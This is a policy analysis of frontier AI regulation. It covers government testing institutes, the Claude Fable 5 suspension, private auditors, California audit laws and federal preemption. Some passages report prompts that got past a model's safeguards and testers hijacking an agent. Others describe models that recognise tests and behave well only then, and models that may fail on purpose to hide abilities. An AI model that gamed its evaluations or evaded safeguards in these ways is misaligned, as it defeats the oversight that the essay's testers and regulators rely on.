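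The effect of lobbying is much harder to measure in days. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the Act. That November, after lobbying by European developers, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The negotiators still reached a deal three weeks later, so the three countries' opposition probably changed the content of the rules more than their date. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The Commission refused, then proposed the Omnibus less than five months later. The companies wanted a delay partly because the standards weren't ready, which was true, so it isn't possible to tell how much their pressure contributed to the postponement.

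### Is it worth being slow?

There is a good case for a slow law. The AI Act binds companies that never agreed to it and affects 450 million people, so elected representatives and governments should have time to debate it and hear from those it will affect. Aidan Gomez found this process missing from rules that a few developers might write for themselves. Consultation can also find mistakes while they are still easy to fix, and a law with broad support is harder for the next government to abandon. Anthropic changed its pause pledge by publishing a new version of its policy, but the Commission needed the Parliament and the Council to agree to postpone the high-risk rules.

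But this is a better justification for the time spent on negotiations than for the rest of the wait. The Scientific Panel's delay did not give anyone a vote or a hearing. The second year of transition is also hard to justify for the largest developers, which were publishing safety frameworks and testing their models before the duties began.

The EU's faster tools are meant to work more quickly than a statute can. The Code took about nine months to draft, compared with more than three years for the Act, and the AI Office can encourage the drafters to update it as methods change. A delegated act, the Commission's fastest tool, needs no new negotiation, but the three months allowed for objections alone are about as long as a frontier developer's typical lead. The Commission has not yet used one to revise the threshold, the number that most obviously needs revision. It could use the time better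 by preparing a new threshold in advance, together with the test results that would justify it.

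## Government testers in Britain and the United States

The European Commission can restrict a dangerous model, but someone has to establish that it is dangerous. Britain and the United States started with testing, and both governments set up bodies to test frontier models around the end of 2023. Neither country has since passed a national law that gives its testers a right to see a model or the power to stop one.

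### Two institutes that test by invitation

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department. It tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, tries to break developers' safeguards, and studies whether models might escape human control. In 2025 it reported having more than 100 technical staff. No act of Parliament created it, and developers give it access to their models voluntarily.

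Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which would put the British figure near $80 million. OpenAI's annualised revenue is $40 billion, 4,000 times CAISSI's budget.

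CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST has been filling in. The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politics shape the findings, while others think it could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, and if the center publishes nothing, outsiders will struggle to tell whether anyone has softened a result.

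The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which the US government crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and uses it to set national standards. CAISI can do a version of the first step when a developer provides a model to test.

Neither institute has a legal right to a fixed testing period. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic worked with the US government, the British institute and private testers for "weeks", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Together they spent thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards.

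### The White House plan to vet models

In early May 2026 the White House was considering a plan, modelled on Britain's approach, to have officials check that frontier models met safety standards before release. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026), citing the New York Times, linked the idea to Anthropic's Mythos, which could find security flaws in almost all websites. Anthropic had held Mythos back, but other developers would soon have similar models and might be less careful.

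The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was much milder. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for cyber abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models cross it. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval.

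An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The difference matters commercially because most developers' leads over competitors are longer than 30 days, but a 90-day wait could use up a whole lead. Neither wait would slow AI itself much, because research inside the company can continue.

The order's vetting provisions cover only hacking, not biological weapons or loss of control, both of which the British institute studies. The provisions don't mention CAISI, but the responsible agencies must consult its parent, NIST, along with several other bodies.

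The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, 62 days after the order and in a small fraction of the time the EU needed for its AI Act. But Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had published neither the framework nor its measures, and had given no date for companies to start using it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and there is no sign it has appeared since.

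Some of the plan's contents reached the press anyway. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models. This would spare small developers a review they could hardly afford. However, the best downloadable models are only about four months behind the closed ones. If the exemption covers them, an ability that puts a closed model under review in January could be available by May in an unreviewed model that anyone can download.

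Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy. Its columnist accepts that nobody would trust secret tests for medicines or cars, but argues that the government has little to hide yet because no one knows how to certify a model as safe. The columnist sees the framework as a way to give officials a head start on what is coming, including for their own cyber operations. That is a decent reason to keep the test questions secret, but a weaker one for hiding how many models the government has reviewed or what happens when one does badly. Publishing the questions would also let developers train for the test.

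The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also points out that the NSA both sets the threshold and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. This would slow the process, but officials could still keep the tests classified and make the final decision.

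Since October, responsibility has moved towards the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton. It started work with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). In early December it gave developers until the end of the year to hire outside auditors. A committee to judge whether developers are complying with the September accord should meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

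### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any power to license models, his Commerce Department issued a directive barring all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both three days earlier. Mythos 5 was a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of security partners. The directive relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

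The trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about the findings, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026). Amazon's motives are unclear because it is both Anthropic's largest investor and a competitor. It may simply have been answering a government request for feedback.

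The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply and had not been told earlier of a national security threat. But according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Amodei did argue with senior officials by phone about how serious the bypass was, and Politico reported that he had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The directive therefore probably surprised Anthropic less than the 90-minute deadline suggests, although the letter gave no details of the concern.

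Anthropic later tested the bypass on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the suspension removed very little danger. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government has not published its evidence.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The government allowed Mythos 5 back for selected American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned the next day.

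The government could evidently stop a release within hours, without a new law, but it was much less well equipped to decide when to do so. The model was released after weeks of testing, partly by the government's own staff, but a report from one company three days later led to the model's withdrawal. Anthropic objected that the same standard would stop nearly every frontier release. It said officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

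The directive also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, while American staff could keep using the model. It was unusual for a government to restrict who could use a model inside a frontier developer, though the restriction seems to have been a side effect of export law.

The episode made the framework that followed in August less voluntary than it looks. Developers now know that if they decline to share a model, the Commerce Department may pull it after launch. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to provide the testers with engineers and significant computing power. This is more than the June order called for from any developer, but Anthropic made the promise to end a dispute, and it gives the testers no lasting right to the access or resources.

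### Tests that models outgrow

Even with better access, testers would still find it hard to measure what the models can do. The British institute tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. It first estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Task length would grow 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Newer models then beat both trends. A government that had planned its cyber defences around the original estimate would have been badly behind within a year, even though the estimate fit the data available at the time.

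METR also ran short of hard tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. A model with a true success rate of 50% on such tasks would solve all five about once in 32 tries, so even a perfect score is only moderately good evidence that a model can do most tasks that long. If a model solves three of the five, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

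Writing more long tasks is slow because METR measures difficulty by paying skilled people to do them. Somebody has to invent a problem that takes days, set up the computer systems it needs, write a way of grading it, and make sure a model can't get the marks without doing the work. By then the models have improved. If horizons double every *D* months and a new suite takes *T* months to build, a task that should be as long as the horizon when the suite is ready needs a length of

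$$h \times 2^{T/D}$$

where *h* is the horizon at the start. With a 16-hour horizon, a four-month doubling time and eight months of work, that comes to 64 hours. Having three people attempt each of 20 such tasks would take 3,840 hours, nearly two years of full-time work for one person. A tester with a fixed budget can afford half as many of these attempts each time the horizon doubles.

Longer tasks are also harder to grade. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older methods would only check the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. The agent might have made a huge mistake along the way, and a tester would have to read every step to find it. There is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world, even for a task as simple as booking a flight.

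Models can also recognise a test. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes the model writing that it suspected it was being tested. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations, but recognises 60% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 4% of tests and underestimate the real rate by more than half. More realistic tests help, but they cost more, and models get better at telling them from real use.

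This problem is worst for tests of how a model tends to behave. Tests of what it can do are more reliable, because a model that completes an attack has shown that it can. But a model might fail on purpose to hide an ability, so a poor result is weaker evidence of what it can do than a good one.

### What reaches officials late

The June 2026 order ties its 30-day period to the date a model goes to outside partners. A model that its developer never plans to release has no such date. A company may ask officials to assess a model under development, but it is not required to. The order therefore gave officials no sure way to learn about the unreleased models that METR found at Anthropic, or about OpenAI's prototype in the Hugging Face attack. As a result, a nonprofit whose staff work inside Anthropic can know more about such models than either government's testers do.

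News of incidents arrives late because developers can be slow to notice what their models have done and slow to report it. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents but only one more to say so publicly, so a rule requiring companies to report within 24 hours of finding out would have saved almost no time. Such a rule would help more when a company knows about an incident and doesn't disclose it. To speed up detection, a regulator would have to require better monitoring or have people inside the company who can read the logs.

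The Super Intelligence Force's instruction to report incidents deals with the second delay. How much it helps depends on what counts as an incident. OpenAI alone had more than 100 organisations to notify by late October, and officials who received every minor case might struggle to find the serious ones. CAISSI has a budget of $10 million, so it isn't well placed to sort them.

### Why testers may still keep up

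To advise on a release, public testers need to know whether a model can do a few particular things, such as carry out an attack on a company network from start to finish, rather than exactly how capable it is. They can test for that ability directly on simulated networks, without timing hundreds of human professionals. The British institute tested OpenAI's Astra this way and found a risk that OpenAI's own simulation had missed.

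Testers have also been quick to find holes in safeguards, which depends more on ingenuity than on long tasks. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, the flaws let an attacker take over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's protections against biological misuse, and some of the reports led to changes in the products. Anthropic rebuilt part of its safeguards in 2025 after government testers found a way around them. CAISI checked Fable 5's new classifier during the 18-day suspension.

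Governments also have knowledge that companies lack. The NSA knows which attacks hostile states are attempting and which defences fail against them. Raising CAISI's budget to the British level would cost about $70 million a year, which is cheap by the industry's standards. OpenAI itself has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

This is a good case for testing safeguards on products. It is a much weaker case that testing can slow AI development, because a safeguard that stops customers from misusing a model doesn't slow the staff who use it to build the next one. The findings in these examples led developers to fix their products, but no publicly known finding by either institute has made a developer postpone a training run. Testing also can't prove that a safeguard has no weaknesses left. If 1,000 varied attempts to break a model all fail, the true success rate could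 still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 successes in a million attempts by the public.

### Acting before the evidence is in

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, calls this an evidence dilemma. Governments that act early, on little evidence, may make rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come first.

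How long it is sensible to wait depends largely on the testers. Suppose a rule costs *C*, and the danger it addresses is real with probability *p* and would do harm *H*. If the government waits, the evidence comes too late with probability *q*. Otherwise the government adopts the rule in time and pays for it then. The average cost of waiting is

$$p\,\bigl[\,qH + (1-q)\,C\,\bigr]$$

Suppose a rule costs *C*, and the danger it addresses has a 10% chance of being real and would do 50*C* of harm. If the evidence comes too late one time in ten, the expected cost of waiting is 0.59*C*, so waiting is better than acting now. If it comes too late four times in ten, the expected cost is about 2.1*C*, and the government should act at once. The two options are equal at about 18%. These numbers are invented, and the formula favors early action by assuming that an early rule works, which the first half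 of the dilemma puts in doubt. But the example shows that slow measurement is a reason to regulate earlier. Developers who argue for waiting until the science is better therefore have a reason to support the testers' budgets, as OpenAI has done.

It is also easier to act early when a measure is easy to reverse. The Fable 5 suspension is an example, though it was handled clumsily. The government acted on thin evidence, and if it was wrong, Anthropic and its customers lost 18 days. A short hold under published rules, with a deadline for the government to show its evidence, would have done less harm and given everyone more information.

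*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills now in Congress that would give testing a legal basis. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a release, which the article says would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

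The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as release, which would close the gap left by the June order. CAISI could also hold developers to limits on how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

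Under that draft, a center with no permanent director and a budget of $10 million could set the pace of AI development. Its power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will be more than 20 times as long by then. The center would have to spend much of that time hiring people and building tests for models that don't exist yet.

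## Private auditors and industry standards bodies

A government that can't hire enough testers can supervise private organisations that do the testing. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Clark was then policy director of OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. In 2026 California passed a weak version of the idea, a draft bill in Congress contained a stronger one, and the head of Google DeepMind proposed a single industry body to do a similar job.

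### Regulatory markets

Under Clark and Hadfield's plan, the government sets a required outcome, such as a limit on a certain kind of accident. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, and each AI developer must buy its regulation from one of them. The private regulator decides how to achieve the outcome, for instance with monitoring hardware, risk-assessment software or a system for handling complaints. The government checks the regulators and can revoke their licences. Regulators can compete on price and the convenience of their methods, but not on safety, because the government sets the same safety standard for all of them.

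The plan is meant to fix two weaknesses of public regulators. A private regulator can pay specialists market rates, which is hard for an American testing center with $10 million a year. It can also change a test as soon as it finds a better one, while the EU took more than five years to go from proposal to enforcement. A later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), adds that private regulators could serve countries that want different outcomes without a global agreement, but concedes that the approach won't work in all circumstances.

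Private regulation may not work for catastrophic risk. The government has to check whether each regulator is achieving the required outcome, which is much easier for common accidents than for disasters that haven't happened yet. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and a lax one lets it rise to 5%. The chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe is 95% under the strict regulator and 77% under the lax one, so a clean record is very weak evidence of which kind a regulator is. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires much of the expertise it was short of in the first place.

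The plan can also fail because the company chooses and pays its own auditor. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could go to another agency if they expected a better rating there.

How badly this distorts an audit depends on how much the auditor has to lose. Suppose it has *n* clients that pay equally, and a client leaves if its audit is strict. A lenient audit keeps the client, but with probability *q* the government finds out and cancels the licence, which costs the auditor all its income. Strictness leaves it with the income from *n* − 1 clients, and leniency with *n*(1 − *q*) on average. Strictness therefore pays only if

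$$q > \frac{1}{n}$$

An auditor with 20 clients has reason to be strict if the government catches more than 5% of lenient audits. With three clients, the government has to catch more than a third. With only one, the threat of losing its licence gives the auditor no reason to be strict, because it would lose the same income by being strict. Because there are so few frontier developers, their auditors may well have only a few clients, unless they also have plenty of other work.

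Fines for negligent auditors would help. A more thorough remedy is to assign each developer an auditor for a fixed term, paid from a levy on the whole industry. But this reduces the competition that Clark and Hadfield rely on to lower prices and improve methods.

### What the state laws require

No state law on frontier AI limits how fast a developer may improve its models. The laws that apply to developers require disclosure, and California's two newest laws regulate auditors.

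| Law | Who is covered | What it requires | Who checks | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, reports on new models and serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
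| RAISE Act, New York | Large frontier developers, also above $500 million | Published safety plans, and incident reports within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 813, California | Auditors that want a state credential | Expertise, sound methods, independence | Government Operations Agency | Loss of the credential | 1 January 2027, with criteria due by May |
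| AB 1405, California | Anyone selling AI audits needed to comply with state law | Registration, independence, minimum contents for reports | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | Unregistered audits banned from 1 January 2029 |

SB 53 is known as a transparency law, but it is a little stronger than that. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so it could enforce a promise to pause if a company wrote one into that document. That gives companies a reason to put such promises in a separate voluntary policy, as Anthropic does. A $1 million fine is also small for a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, which takes in that much in about 13 minutes.

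Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, normally every three months. Officials can learn something about unreleased models this way, which the federal testing order of June 2026 did not ensure. But they get only the developer's own assessment, and they can't order the developer to stop using the model.

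New York came closer to setting a limit when its legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended RAISE Act leaves out this ban. WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) reports that developers must register from November 2026, before the law takes effect in January.

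Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups it with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. Anthropic supported all three.

California's two audit laws came next. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws don't require developers to have an audit, despite that headline. SB 813 states that nobody has to undergo one to develop or use AI in the state. AB 1405 applies to audits that state law requires, but the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, pointed out when it opposed SB 813 that California has no general rule that private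 companies must have their AI audited. California has therefore regulated AI auditors before requiring many companies to hire them.

AB 1405's rules on independence are fairly strict. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that auditors may not have a financial, business or employment interest likely to affect their objectivity. They can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who worked for the client in the past 12 months and was responsible there for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports and evidence for ten years.

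The signed text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an auditor with the state credential accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This stops a company from paying only for a good report, but not from hiring a different auditor the next year, which is the pressure that matters in the calculation above.

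Nine days after signing both laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. The criteria for credentialed auditors, originally due by January 2028, must now be ready by 1 May 2027. The register is due to open the same year, though Mondaq gives both May and December as the deadline. Newsom also asked for expert advice by 16 November 2026 on stationing auditors inside frontier developers, much as METR's staff now work inside Anthropic, and on a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government could verify. The switch would give the state a way to stop a model, which none of the laws in the table provides.

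### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

By March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney had rewritten his bill SB 813 to create something close to a regulatory market for AI. The Attorney General would approve private certifiers, each with its own plan for assessing models. If a certified model injured somebody or damaged property, certification would be a defence against the resulting lawsuit unless the misconduct was intentional.

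| Version | Who approves the auditors | Who sets the standards | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Each certifier, in its own plan | A defence against everything except intentional misconduct |
| After the April 2025 hearing | Attorney General | Each certifier, above a state minimum | The court presumes that the developer took due care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
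| Drafts of 2026, until August | A new state commission | By mid-2026, the commission | No presumption |
| Signed in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | No new state standards; the agency identifies existing ones | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The shield was meant to encourage companies to volunteer. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), a staff analysis of the March draft, warned that the shield would remove the main reason to be careful after certification. In its example, a company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one kills a pedestrian, the family can't recover damages from the company or the developer, even if both were negligent. A company might even avoid looking for faults, so that nobody could accuse it of causing harm on purpose.

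The analysis also predicted a race to the bottom among certifiers competing for clients. Each certifier would have audited its own independence, and the Attorney General could not have changed the certifier's plan. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organisations were qualified. With so few certifiers, developers would have little choice between them, which would limit the race to the bottom, but the state would find it hard to cancel the licence of a certifier it couldn't replace.

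A group of academics and civil society experts supported the draft because AI changes too quickly for a traditional agency to regulate. That is a reason to let private experts write and update the tests, but it doesn't explain why passing them should protect a company from being sued.

By mid-2026, SB 813 called for a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators removed the commission and its standards on 24 August, 16 days before Newsom signed the bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the successive versions, shows that the protection from liability was gone well before then.

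The remaining clause changes less than either side suggested. California's trial lawyers had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. The Business Software Alliance worried that the clause would push companies into buying audits because a court might hold the lack of one against them. The signed law partly addresses this concern, since failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make a company liable. Audits bought for legal protection would improve safety only if they were demanding. The Alliance also objected, fairly, that the law sets no minimum experience for auditors and doesn't require anyone to validate their methods.

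### Hassabis' standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one industry body instead of competing auditors. He published the plan on 14 July 2026, two weeks after the government lifted its controls on Claude Fable 5, and wanted the body to be operating by the end of the year.

TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a proposed body whose board would consist mostly of independent technical experts, alongside people from industry, government and open-source projects. Developers would fund it and the federal government would oversee it. The body would set the benchmark scores that define a frontier-class model and update them as models improve, which avoids the trouble the EU has had with a fixed number written into law. It would test these models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for deception and attempts to get around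 safeguards. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* adds that it would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs on national security tests. Start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier would be exempt.

Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first voluntarily submit each frontier model up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, every model, open or closed, domestic or foreign, would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. Hassabis doesn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models, and a ban on the US market would do little to restrict weights that anyone can download.

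The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day. Altman called it thoughtful, and Musk said it was "certainly a good starting point for discussions". Amodei wanted the government to have more power. In June he had proposed mandatory testing by a qualified outside body for models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring on the other dangers sooner. The tester could be a public agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration or a group of licensed private organisations, an option he based on regulatory markets. Either way, the government could block a release, with protections against political favouritism.

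Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reports that the proposed body could also slow the industry if needed. But the plan's specific powers mostly concern testing and release, and the body would need some control over training or internal use to slow development itself.

Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates securities brokers in the United States. FINRA is a private organisation funded mainly by fees from the firms it regulates. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to be members, so they can't avoid FINRA's rules by resigning.

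These features would answer many of the objections to a voluntary club of developers, but membership is voluntary in Hassabis' first stage. An AI body would also have far fewer members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and few of them could damage it by complaining or withholding money. An AI body with six members of equal size would get a sixth of its income from each, and most people qualified to work there would be former or future employees of one of the six.

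A private regulator with a narrow remit can also miss misconduct that falls outside it. FINRA and its predecessor repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an investment-advice business outside their authority. A body that examined models before release could similarly miss what a developer does with them internally.

### Federal law against state law

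Many technology companies would rather follow one federal law than different laws in every state. Congress can arrange this through preemption, which means federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Federal law can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so.

Congress has twice refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach a ban to the annual defence bill also failed. In a December 2025 order, President Trump set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws he considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act, saying states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los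 Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

The most detailed answer came on 4 June from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, though states could still have regulated its use. In exchange, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could therefore cost $365 million, far more than under SB 53. The government's testing center, which would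 have licensed the auditors, would have received $300 million over three years, about ten times its present budget.

This would have been a real audit requirement, unlike anything in California's laws. But developers would still have hired their own auditors, and the audits would have checked whether a company followed its own safety plan. The top place on Epoch AI's index changes about every seven weeks, so three or four new leading models could come out between audits.

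Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft bill within hours. The bill would have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which critics saw as little different from abolishing them. Three years is a long time to freeze state laws on a technology whose time horizon doubles about every four months. The bill's audit rules would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

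Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers in three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This requirement bears most directly on the pace of AI, though an auditor could only describe how fast models were improving each other. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

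Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives to override a veto by Trump. At a debate on 1 December, neither Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, nor Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, expected a comprehensive law within a year. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, expected some federal action but doubted that it would be comprehensive (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

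The argument for a single national law is weaker for frontier developers than for small companies. Complying with 50 different laws is a serious problem for a small company that sells a hiring tool nationwide. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to a few companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the two laws' requirements overlap heavily. One federal standard would be simpler, and it could be stricter than any state's. But if Congress capped what states could require before agreeing on strong federal rules, states would lose the power to act during the years when models were changing fastest.

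### Expert knowledge and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribery, because a body that gets its money, staff and information from a few companies can easily start to see problems the way those companies do.

The developers' choices give some grounds for suspicion. OpenAI's chief executive praised Hassabis' voluntary, industry-funded plan in July, and in August a trade association that counts OpenAI and Microsoft among its members opposed California's auditor law. A trade association doesn't speak for every member on every bill, so its opposition is weaker evidence of OpenAI's position than a statement from OpenAI would be. xAI, whose owner also welcomed the standards body, sued to block Colorado's AI law before the state replaced it with a weaker one. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far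 Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) reported that AI companies had put hundreds of millions of dollars into political committees that year.

Anthropic fits the pattern less well. It backed three state laws that apply to itself, and it wants the government to be able to block its models. But those laws mostly require things Anthropic was already doing, so they demand less change from it than they might from a less careful rival. Letting the government block a release would be a much bigger sacrifice, and no American law yet grants that power.

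Regulators need the companies' help. Schruers argued in December that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures, and the people who know most about how frontier models fail mostly work for the companies that build them. When California's chamber of commerce and the lobby group TechNet opposed the 2025 version of SB 813, they complained that it left industry out. The signed law puts engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts in the working groups that help identify standards. Including rivals is sensible because they have a reason to object if one company proposes a test that only its own models would pass, though they won't necessarily object to a test that is easy for all of them.

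It is therefore much safer to let developers help design tests than to let them choose the tester, pay it directly or vote on the passing score. The independent majority Hassabis proposes would stop developers from controlling the vote, provided somebody outside the industry appointed it. Neither his plan nor California's laws let a public body choose the auditor, although a single standards body would at least stop developers from shopping around. Fiefia said that Utah's legislators are still working out how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors.

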